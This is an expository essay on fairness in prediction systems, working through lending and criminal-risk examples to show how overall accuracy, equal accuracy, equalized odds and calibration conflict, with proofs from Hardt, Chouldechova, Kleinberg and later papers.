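# Whether accuracy can stand in for fairness when prediction systems serve majority and minority groups

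## Accuracy, error rates and the question of fairness

A prediction system estimates something uncertain about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, someone on parole will commit another crime, or a patient has a disease. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers act on these estimates. Developers usually judge the systems by overall accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct across everyone.

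High accuracy matters because a wrong prediction can deny someone a loan or their freedom. But an accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on a small group, or whether two groups suffer different kinds of error. Researchers have proposed dozens of other measures to detect such differences, and lawmakers have mostly left it to others to choose among them. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it.

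### From past cases to a decision

Most prediction systems learn from past cases. Suppose a bank has records of its former borrowers: their incomes, their debts, and whether they defaulted. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the first two items with the third, and produces a rule that the bank can apply to new applicants. The rule gives each applicant a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the person's chance of the outcome, in this case default. (Commercial credit scores run the other way, with high numbers for safe borrowers.)

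Many algorithms look for a good rule by minimising the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the risk score and the outcome, with default coded as 1 and repayment as 0. Take 100 borrowers whose records look identical, 20 of whom defaulted. A score of 0 for all of them gives a mean squared error of 0.20, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.25. A score of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and no other single score does better. The error is therefore lowest when scores match real frequencies. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), the standard textbook, states that the ideal score for any combination of characteristics is the share of people with that combination who have the outcome. Real records seldom include enough people with every combination, so the algorithm has to approximate that share.

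To decide who gets a loan, the bank sets a threshold, the risk score above which the system classes a person as positive. Here a positive is a predicted defaulter, and the bank refuses the loan. If the scores are right, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest wrong predictions on average. A bank that wants profit will choose differently. In Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive explanation of thresholds, an imaginary bank earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. A loan to someone whose chance of default is p then brings in 300(1 − p) − 700p dollars on average, which is above zero only when p is below 0.3. This bank would therefore refuse an applicant with a score of 0.4, who would get the loan under the 0.5 threshold because accuracy counts the lost $700 and the forgone $300 as one mistake each.

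All of this depends on the outcome recorded in the data, which may differ from what the system is meant to predict. Barocas and his co-authors give the example of criminal risk assessment, which uses arrests as a stand-in for crime because nobody can directly observe who commits crimes. Even "default" is a loose label in the American credit data they analyse, which record whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on an account, or had a new debt-collection account or public record, in a certain period.

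### Four results and the rates drawn from them

With two possible outcomes and two possible predictions, every case ends in one of four ways. The table shows them for 100 borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows.

| | Predicted to default | Predicted to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 20 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Repaid | 10 false positives | 65 true negatives |

The system was right about 20 + 65 people, so its overall accuracy is 85%. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome being predicted occurs, is (20 + 5)/100, or 25%. The base rate matters when judging accuracy, because a bank that predicted repayment for everybody would be right 75% of the time without using any information about individuals.

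The false positive and false negative rates measure the two kinds of mistake separately. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly predicts to have it. Here it is 10 of the 75 who repaid, or about 13%, and the bank would have refused these 10 sound borrowers. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system wrongly predicts not to have it, which is 5 of the 25 who defaulted, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of people predicted to have the outcome who do have it. Of the 30 people predicted to default, 20 did, or 67%. An applicant who knows that she will repay has reason to care about the false positive rate, since it gives the chance that the bank will misjudge someone like her. A loan officer looking at a prediction of default needs the positive predictive value, which gives the chance that the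 prediction is correct.

The "positive" outcome is the one the system is built to detect, whether or not it is good, and authors differ on which outcome they call positive. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) counts repayment as the positive outcome in lending, so its false negatives are the false positives in the table above.

Suppose 80 of the 100 borrowers belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority. Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a performance measure separately for each group, might produce the following results.

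| | All 100 | Majority (80) | Minority (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| False negatives | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| True negatives | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 65% |
| Base rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 7% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| Share approved for a loan | 70% | 75% | 50% |

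Group accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct within one group, is 90% for the majority and 65% for the minority. The system therefore does not satisfy equal accuracy, which requires group accuracy to be the same for every group. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any group, is 65%. The bank could achieve equal accuracy by making its predictions for the majority worse until only 65% were correct, but this would not help the minority. Philosophers call reaching equality in this way levelling down.

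Another criterion, demographic parity, requires that equal shares of each group receive a positive prediction. Here the shares are 25% and 50%. A looser version uses the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. For the minority borrowers it is 50/75, or 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold that some writers derive from the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law. Hardt, Price and Srebro object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also object that it would rule out even perfect predictions when base rates differ. In a 2016 blog post, *approaching fairness*, Hardt added that such uneven selection can happen without malice, when an advertiser knows the majority well but has so little data on the minority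 that it is practically guessing.

Hardt, Price and Srebro instead proposed equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Perfect predictions always meet this criterion. The bank's system does not, because its false positive rate is 7% for one group and 40% for the other, although its false negative rate is 20% for both.

Calibration within groups applies to the risk score, before any threshold. It requires that, in each group, a fraction s of the people with score s have the outcome. For example, 30% of applicants with a score of 0.3 should default in both the minority and majority groups. When base rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy all these criteria at once, so someone has to choose which to satisfy.

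### Hardt's case for looking at group accuracy

Two years before the work on equalized odds, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt took a more favourable view of accuracy. In *How big data is unfair* (2014), an essay for general readers, he argued against the belief that machine learning is fair by default. As an example of that belief, he cited a Financial Times column on predictive policing, in which a former Chicago police computer expert said the program had nothing to do with race, only with "multi-variable equations".

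Hardt's first reply was that an algorithm trained on biased decisions will pick up the bias, and that deleting race from the data does not prevent this, because other attributes reveal it. But he thought the problem would persist even with unbiased data. A system generally improves with more cases, and a minority by definition provides proportionately fewer of them, so models of minorities will tend to be worse.

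According to Hardt, this happens only if the patterns learned from the population as a whole fail to carry over to the minority. If the two groups are alike in everything relevant to the prediction, extra cases from either help both. He illustrated the failure with a social network that tries to tell real user names from fake ones. Among white Americans, a real name is typically short and common, and a unique name looks suspicious. In a group with more varied names, a unique name may be genuine. The same feature is then evidence for opposite conclusions in the two groups, and an algorithm that fits the bulk of the data will learn the majority's pattern. Google, Facebook and other companies had in fact tried to block users with uncommon names, presuming the names were fake, in a controversy known as the "Nymwars".

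Hardt saw several obstacles to the obvious remedy, a separate model for each group. The developer would have to record group membership and act on it, which many people find objectionable in itself. Minorities also overlap and have no clear boundaries. Even if one simple rule classifies the majority correctly and another classifies the minority correctly, finding the combination of the two can be computationally much harder than finding either one. Hardt also did not expect better methods for using scarce data to close the gap in accuracy, because developers would apply the same methods to the majority and improve its predictions too.

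The argument establishes only a tendency. A minority's share of the data matters less than how many of its members the data include and how much their patterns differ from the majority's. A tenth of ten million records, for example, is still a million people. Only experiments can show how much extra data would help and when it would stop helping.

Because Hardt expected accuracy to differ between majority and minority groups, he wrote that, in this case, "accuracy as a proxy for fairness seems appropriate". He meant accuracy within each group. In his next sentence, he wrote that a system that sorts the majority accurately but does no better than a coin toss on minorities is blatantly unfair, however high its overall accuracy. He compared it to a college that tosses a coin to decide on minority applicants and reads everyone else's file carefully.

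Some arithmetic shows how well overall accuracy can hide such a system. Let the majority be 90% of the population and always classed correctly, and let a coin toss decide every minority case. Then

overall accuracy = 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

Hardt used the same figures in reverse when he asked what a 5% error means. The system might be wrong 5% of the time for everyone, or it might be wrong about half of all ethnic names and never wrong about the rest. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size, so errors about a smaller group lower it less. If the minority made up 2% of the population, a system that was wrong about half of them and right about everyone else would be 99% accurate overall.

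Hanna Wallach, another computer scientist, replied within months. In the reply, excerpted in The Living Library's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, she observed that aiming for good average performance, as machine learning usually does, may harm people in a minority. She urged researchers to start from social questions and gather the data needed to answer them, rather than start from whatever data was available. Warnings about average performance are now routine, and Google tells developers in its course page *Fairness* that strong results for most examples may mask poor results for a minority.

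Reporting accuracy by group can show that a system does no better than a coin toss for a minority, but not why. There may be too few minority cases, or the model may be applying a majority pattern that does not fit them. A developer can work on both problems. But the outcomes may also be too noisy for any model to predict reliably from the available information. Hardt knew of no principled method for telling such noise from a modelling error.

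### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Hardt argued that unequal accuracy between groups is unfair. It does not follow that equal accuracy makes a system fair, though that is an easy inference to make. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025), a paper on editing trained models by combining their parameters, presents equal accuracy as a notion of fairness that ensures all subgroups receive "equally reliable predictions".

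A system that is 80% accurate for each of two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, both with a base rate of 50%, makes 200 mistakes in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 350 |
| False negatives | 50 | 150 |
| False positives | 150 | 50 |
| True negatives | 350 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
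| Positive predictive value | 75% | 87.5% |

The two groups repay equally often, but the bank approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B. A sound borrower is three times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B, and an unsound borrower is three times as likely to get a loan in group B as in group A. The predictions also aren't equally reliable in a way that would help a loan officer, since a prediction of default is right 75% of the time in group A and 87.5% in group B.

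The reason is visible in the formula for a group's error:

error = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

When a system is equally accurate for two groups, their total error rates are the same, but the mix of false positives and false negatives can differ. In an extreme case from Grazioso and colleagues, a lender approves every man and refuses every woman. Half of the men and half of the women would have repaid, so the lender is 50% accurate for both groups. They also describe a hospital system that is 85% accurate for every group of patients, but whose errors are all routine cases marked urgent in one group and all emergencies marked routine in another.

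Hardt himself came to the same view. In lecture slides for *CS 294* (2017), his course on fairness in machine learning, he wrote that equal accuracy discourages laziness about groups that are harder to predict and permits perfect predictions. But he objected that "Error types matter!" and that a decision-maker could make up for rejecting qualified women by accepting unqualified men. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), the statisticians and computer scientists Berk, Heidari and colleagues attribute the weakness to the assumption that a true negative is as desirable as a true positive. The measure may be suitable where that is roughly true. It is hard to defend in parole decisions, where one error keeps a harmless person in prison and the other releases a dangerous one.

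Equalized odds would expose the difference between groups A and B. It is a stricter form of equal accuracy only when the groups share a base rate, though Grazioso and colleagues suggest that it always is. If a system has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, it is 80% accurate in a group with a base rate of 50% and 86% accurate in a group with a base rate of 20%.

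### Three claims about accuracy

Equality of either kind faces a further objection. Barocas and his co-authors note that when base rates differ, the best possible predictions will generally have different error rates in different groups. To equalize the rates, a developer must make predictions for some group worse than they could be, and critics ask, "How is that fair?" Perhaps each group is owed only the most accurate predictions that anyone could make for it. Barocas and his co-authors answer that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by mistakes, often groups that are already badly off, and that publishing the rates gives developers a reason to collect better data. The word "attainable" needs care for the same reason, because the accuracy a bank can attain for a minority depends on what information it has chosen to collect about that group's members.

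Accuracy can therefore stand in for fairness in three different ways, and evidence against one need not count against the others:

1. High overall accuracy is enough. A system that is right often enough across the whole population is fair, and nobody need check its results group by group.
2. Equal accuracy is enough. A system is fair if it is right equally often in every group, whatever kinds of error each group suffers.
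3. The best attainable accuracy for each group is enough. A system is fair if no group could have more accurate predictions than it gets, even if one group's predictions remain worse than another's.

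## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

Equal accuracy, equalized odds and calibration within groups conflict when base rates differ between groups, even though each can sound like a demand that a system work equally well for every group. Several short proofs show how, and most need only the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

### Equal accuracy and equalized odds

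Write p for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate and FNR for its false negative rate. Restated for accuracy, the earlier formula for a group's error becomes

group accuracy = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR).

Suppose the system satisfies equalized odds, so that groups A and B have the same FPR and the same FNR. Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's then leaves

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (p_A − p_B)(FPR − FNR).

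A system that satisfies equalized odds is equally accurate for both groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the system's false positive rate equals its false negative rate.

Carnegie Mellon's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) gives an example in which equalized odds holds but accuracy differs between groups. A judge rolls a 20-sided die for each defendant, detains those for whom it shows a 1, and releases everyone else. Every group has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 95%, so the judge satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. But the judge decides correctly for 50% of defendants in a group with a base rate of 50%, and for 68% in a group with a base rate of 30%. Because the judge decides at random, the example also shows that equalized odds doesn't guarantee competence.

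Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equalized odds, because two groups can have the same accuracy even if one group's errors are mostly false positives and the other's are mostly false negatives. When base rates differ between the groups and the false positive rate differs from the false negative rate, a developer has to choose between equal accuracy and equalized odds.

### Chouldechova's identity

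Equalized odds also conflicts with equal positive predictive values. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), where she studied COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The proof counts people. In a group of N, the true positives number N × p × (1 − FNR) and the false positives number N × (1 − p) × FPR. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the true positives' share of the two together, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false positives for each true positive:

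(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)).

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of the outcome, is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group also has a higher false positive rate. The table shows this for two groups of 600 people, each with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30%.

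| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positives | 210 | 126 |
| False negatives | 90 | 54 |
| False positives | 140 | 84 |
| True negatives | 160 | 336 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 77% |

A positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system catches the same share of people with the outcome. Yet someone without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. Accuracy also differs between the groups. Putting the identity into the formula for accuracy shows that, when PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the share of wrong predictions is proportional to the base rate. Here it is 0.767 times the base rate, so 38% of predictions are wrong for group A and 23% for group B.

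*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two exceptions to the conflict, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. Hardt's lecture slides show a third. If a system never produces a false positive, its PPV is 100% in every group, however many people with the outcome it misses. Two groups with different base rates can then have equal PPVs and the same FNR, such as 40%. Hardt rules out this exception by also requiring equal negative predictive values, meaning that among people predicted not to have the outcome, the same share of each group doesn't have it. The example fails this requirement, since those shares would be 71% for a base rate of 50% and 85% for a base rate of 30%.

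The identity holds for both good and bad classifiers, but it doesn't fix the size of the gap. If a better model raised the PPV to 90% and cut the FNR to 10% in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 4.3%, and the gap between them would shrink from 27 percentage points to 6. Unequal base rates alone therefore don't excuse a wide gap. The identity also doesn't require a gap when base rates are equal, as they were for the bank's majority and minority borrowers. A gap there must have another cause, such as a model that has learned the majority's pattern.

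### The theorem on risk scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions, while calibration within groups concerns scores. As Chouldechova points out, a score can be calibrated within groups and still have unequal PPVs. With a calibrated score, each group's PPV is the average score of its members above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the people above it mostly score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the PPVs will be near 90% and 60%.

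Scores need their own theorem, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, supplied it. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within groups.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
3. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Conditions 2 and 3 are the score versions of equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

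The proof starts with calibration, which means that if ten people in one group each have a score of 0.3, three of them have the outcome. Their scores also add up to three. The same match holds at every score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate.

Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's average score is (1 − p)x + py, and this must equal p. Rearranged,

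x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Conditions 2 and 3 require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and x must equal two different multiples of 1 − y. That is possible only if 1 − y is zero, so y is 1 and x is 0. Since scores run from 0 to 1, these averages mean that everyone with the outcome scored 1 and everyone without it scored 0, so the score is perfect.

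Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a calibrated score averages 0.7 in both groups for people with the outcome. The score for people without it must then average 0.30 in the first group and 0.13 in the second. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for carriers must misstate the probabilities for one sex, give healthy women and healthy men different average scores, or give female and male carriers different average scores.

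If base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold without perfect prediction. Giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies them, but those scores don't distinguish between people. When people with identical records must get identical scores, deciding whether a more informative score exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Real systems never meet such conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If each condition holds to within a factor of 1 ± ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

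f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, so two groups whose base rates differ by 20 percentage points could meet the conditions only with a score that averaged at least 0.895 for people with the outcome. For a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32, and the theorem rules out nothing for these groups. The theorem doesn't show how close an ordinary score can come to meeting all three conditions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites experiments in which allowing small violations made it possible to meet several criteria at once, and shows that the conflict doesn't always arise when predicting a quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

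The theorem holds whether or not the scores use group membership, and it applies to a human judge's estimates as well as an algorithm's. It gives no reason to prefer one condition to another, and the paper that proves it explicitly recommends none. The choice depends on what people do with the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to further examination, and equal false positive rates for detention. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores.

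### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

Each of these proofs applies its conflicting criteria to a single output, either the prediction or the score. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead required the score to be calibrated and the decisions, made by applying one threshold to everybody, to have equal error rates across groups.

Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Among the people it flags, 78% in the first group and 60% in the second have the outcome. Among those it doesn't flag, 27% in the first group and 14% in the second have it. These shares can replace the predictions as scores, so that people in the first group get 0.78 or 0.27 and people in the second get 0.60 or 0.14. The scores are calibrated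 because each one equals the share of people in that group with that score who have the outcome. Any threshold between 0.27 and 0.60 gives back the original classifier, with its equal error rates.

Both impossibility results still hold. The positive predictive values are unequal, at 78% and 60%, as Chouldechova's identity requires. People without the outcome have an average score of 0.37 in the first group and 0.23 in the second, which violates Kleinberg's second condition. Accuracy also differs slightly, at 75% and 77%.

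Reich and Vijaykumar proved that the construction works exactly when, in each group, the PPV is at least as high as the threshold and the share of unflagged people who have the outcome is below it. At a threshold of 0.7, the example would fail because only 60% of the flagged people in the second group have the outcome. Better data make these conditions easier to meet by allowing lower error rates in both groups.

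The method has drawbacks. The designer must know the decision-maker's threshold in advance, or at least a narrow range for it, and must generally use group membership to compute the scores. The scores also hide information, since in the example everyone flagged in a group looks equally risky. Reich and Vijaykumar's full algorithm searches for the most accurate scores that meet the conditions, but it partly randomises them, so two people with the same record may receive different scores.

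They tested the algorithm on COMPAS scores, where it removed the racial gap in error rates at a threshold of 0.54 and kept the scores calibrated. They also tested a milder version on an American household survey with more than 1,800 variables, to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. An imaginary lender used the predictions to approve loans. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. With the adjusted scores, it approved 72.7% of each group, and its loss, in the study's units, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Keeping the scores calibrated added nothing to that loss. When sensitive variables were left out of the data, a common alternative, the lender approved fewer applicants who could not pay. But its approval rates for creditworthy applicants in the two groups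 also fell, to 60.3% and 51.8%, and its loss was higher, at 0.591.

### When people respond to the rule

All the results so far treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, after considering how an algorithm will classify them. Complying costs some people more than others. It raises everyone's chance of a favourable decision by E, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, with compliance as the positive outcome. If a favourable decision is worth r, a person complies when their cost is no more than r × E. The base rate of compliance therefore depends on the classifier and on the stakes r.

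This suggests a design in two stages. The institution first equalizes the error rates, randomizing some decisions if necessary. It can do this without knowing the base rates, because each error rate is calculated separately among those who comply or among those who don't. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply equally often. The two groups then have identical tables of results, and therefore equal error rates, equal PPVs and equal accuracy. Penn and Patty prove that such a design always exists in their model. This is consistent with Kleinberg's theorem, because equal base rates are one of its two exceptions.

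The drawback is usually that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, compliance costs follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but a higher average in group Y. Without incentives, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y comply. Larger rewards or penalties for group Y alone raise its compliance to 50%. Because group Y's whole cost curve is higher, no single level of rewards and penalties for both groups could make their compliance equal.

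If the two cost curves cross, setting the same stakes for everyone can be enough, but the results may be unwelcome. In a second example, doing so raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only common level of stakes that works rewards people for breaking the rule, and compliance falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both. The model suits ongoing choices such as paying tax. Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past crimes, which people can't change in response to a classifier, so their solution is unavailable in some of the cases where the conflict matters most.

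### Longer lists of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of fairness criteria, however long, can certify that two groups are alike in every respect that a criterion could test. They treat a criterion as a comparison of averages, such as the average income of each group or the share that a classifier selects. Suppose a list compares average income and average debt, and the groups match on both. High earners may still carry the most debt in one group and the least in the other. A criterion that compares the average of income multiplied by debt would detect this difference, but adding it to the list would still leave some other difference untested.

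The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. The groups satisfy a criterion if the vector is at right angles to its direction. Because the space has infinitely many dimensions, a nonzero difference can be at right angles to every direction on a finite list. The groups then fail the criterion that corresponds to the direction of the difference itself. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one does not require the groups to have different base rates.

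The result is weaker as a claim about fairness than the paper's language suggests. It counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody has reason to care about. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that someone who cares about a limited family of criteria can check them all. They advise choosing criteria for the people affected instead of working through a list.

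They also give a unified proof that, when base rates differ, demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration conflict in every pairing. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so a calibrated score can't have the same distribution in both groups. For demographic parity and equalized odds, the share of a group receiving a positive prediction is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, and under equalized odds the shares differ by

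(p_A − p_B)(1 − FNR − FPR).

Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the false negative rate and false positive rate add up to 1, which means that the system flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, requires reliable records of the true outcome. Grazioso and colleagues find that the two criteria can coexist under very specific conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes.

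Matsui Smola and Smola's new result limits how informative decisions can be when fairness is only partial. They measure informativeness as 1 − FNR − FPR. This measure times the gap in base rates can't exceed the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions plus the larger of the gaps in their error rates. For example, if base rates are 50% and 30%, and both groups have an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 20%, the product is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 points. The shares of positive predictions are 45% and 35%, and the error rates don't differ, so this classifier is exactly at the limit.

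In experiments with two sets of income data and the COMPAS data, the most informative decisions that satisfied equalized odds were as informative for the harder-to-predict group as the best threshold on the same score. All the information lost came from the group that was easier to predict. By this measure, equalized odds produced levelling down, which counts against treating it as an improvement for the worse-served group.

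### Equal accuracy against attainable accuracy

Equal accuracy can have the same effect, even on its own and with equal base rates. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves an inequality that relates a system's average cost to the ratio of the costs borne by two groups. When the cost is simply the share of wrong predictions and the ratio is 1, the inequality reduces to

overall error ≥ the lowest attainable error for the harder-to-predict group.

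If both groups have the same error rate, the overall error rate is also the same, so it can't be lower than the lowest rate attainable for the group that is harder to predict. Suppose the lowest attainable error is 5% for a majority that makes up 90% of the population and 20% for the minority. Serving each group as well as possible gives an overall error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Requiring equal accuracy raises the overall error to at least 20%, at least quadrupling the majority's error rate without reducing the minority's.

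When one group is harder to predict even for the best possible system, the claim that equal accuracy is enough for fairness directly conflicts with the claim that the best attainable accuracy for each group is enough. This conflict arises with a single measure of error, whereas the theorems about base rates concern conflicts between several measures.

Than presents another theorem, which guarantees that, for some possible population, the expected ratio of the two groups' error rates is at least 1/4, with a floor on the denominator to avoid dividing by very small numbers. A ratio of 1 means equal error rates, so a system that served both groups equally badly would satisfy the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't prove, as Than claims, that learning from limited data creates disparity even where a perfect rule exists. Hardt's argument that small groups supply fewer cases is a better reason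 to expect such gaps, and experiments can test it.

The inequality about attainable error also holds when a developer considers only one family of models, such as simple linear rules. The limit is then the lowest error that any model in the family achieves for the harder group, and a richer model or more informative data might lower it. If the minority's 20% error came from a poor choice of model and a better one could reach 8%, equalizing accuracy would raise the majority's error by 3 percentage points instead of 15. The theorem applies whether or not a better model exists, so the developer can't use it to find out which is true.

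## Proofs of what an accurate model guarantees each group

Many developers impose none of these criteria and only train a model to make its average error as small as possible. If they succeed, the model's score must be close to calibrated within each group, but this guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. The model will also generally violate equalized odds and demographic parity when base rates differ.

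### Excess risk and calibration

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) compares a model's score with the ideal score for each combination of characteristics, including group membership. Even the ideal score has some error, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Excess risk is the model's average loss minus the ideal score's. For example, if the loss is squared error and averages 0.1501 for the model and 0.1500 for the ideal score, the excess risk is 0.0001.

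A group's calibration error is the average distance between its members' scores and the actual frequency of the outcome among members with the same score. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues prove that

calibration error in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / group's share of the population).

With an excess risk of 0.0001, scores can be off by an average of up to 2.1 percentage points for a group that makes up 95% of the population and up to 8.9 points for one that makes up 5%.

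The group's share matters because excess risk is an average over the whole population. For squared loss, it equals the average squared gap between the model's score and the ideal score. If the whole gap falls on 5% of the population, the average squared gap within that group is 20 times as large, or 0.002. The average gap within the group can't exceed the square root of that, 0.045. Comparing scores with frequencies can only reduce this figure, since overestimates and underestimates at the same score offset each other. This reasoning gives half the published limit, and the proof in the paper's appendix also works without the factor of 2.

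A model can reach the smaller limit by matching the ideal score for the majority but scoring every minority member 4.5 percentage points too low. Its excess risk is then 0.0001, so a developer who watched only the overall error would see it rise from 0.1500 to 0.1501.

The guarantee becomes tighter with more data. In the cases that Liu and colleagues analyse, excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. For a group with share p, the limit on calibration error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pn), where pn is roughly the number of group members in the data. Halving the limit therefore takes four times as many group members. Liu and colleagues also construct a worst case in which no linear score learned from the data can improve at a faster rate. The guarantee thus depends on the number of minority cases, whatever their share, which makes Hardt's argument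 about small groups more exact.

Besides a shortage of data, excess risk can come from a family of models that is too simple, or from records that don't reveal group membership when it matters. In Hardt's example of unusual names, suppose a unique name is fake 80% of the time in the majority and 10% of the time in a minority that supplies a tenth of all unique names. The best score that ignores ethnicity is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. This overstates the risk for the minority by 63 percentage points, no matter how many names the company collects.

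Nobody can measure excess risk directly, because the ideal score is unknown in practice. Liu and colleagues checked calibration instead, using income records for 48,842 people and criminal records for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fitted logistic regression, a simple standard model, without a fairness constraint. In the income data, the confidence intervals for men and women overlapped at every score level, as did those for racial groups, even when the model had no access to sex or race. With more training data, knowing a person's group added less to the score's prediction, but the gap in average scores between people in different groups who had the same outcome did not shrink. The overlap is weaker evidence for small groups because their confidence intervals are wide.

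Calibration is also a modest thing to guarantee, since scoring everyone at their group's base rate achieves it without distinguishing between the group's members.

### Why an accurate score violates the other criteria

Calibrated scores violate demographic parity when base rates differ, and so do scores accurate enough to be nearly calibrated. Liu and colleagues measure the violation as the average distance between a group's mean score and the overall mean, and show that for squared loss it is at least

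spread − 2 × √(excess risk),

where the spread is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, counting each group by its size. For equalized odds, they compare the mean score of a group's members with a given outcome with the mean for everyone with that outcome. This gap is at least

noise × spread − 2 × √(excess risk),

where the noise is the fraction of the outcome's variance that even the ideal score can't predict.

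If 200 of 1,000 people belong to a group with a base rate of 50% and the other 800 to a group with a base rate of 25%, the overall base rate is 30% and the spread is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the noise is one half and the excess risk is 0.0001, the gap for demographic parity is at least 0.06 and the gap for equalized odds is at least 0.02.

Fitting the same records better reduces excess risk and makes these gaps harder to avoid. Collecting more informative records can reduce the noise, which makes a smaller gap in equalized odds possible. If a developer reports only that a model has become more accurate, readers can't tell which of the two has happened.

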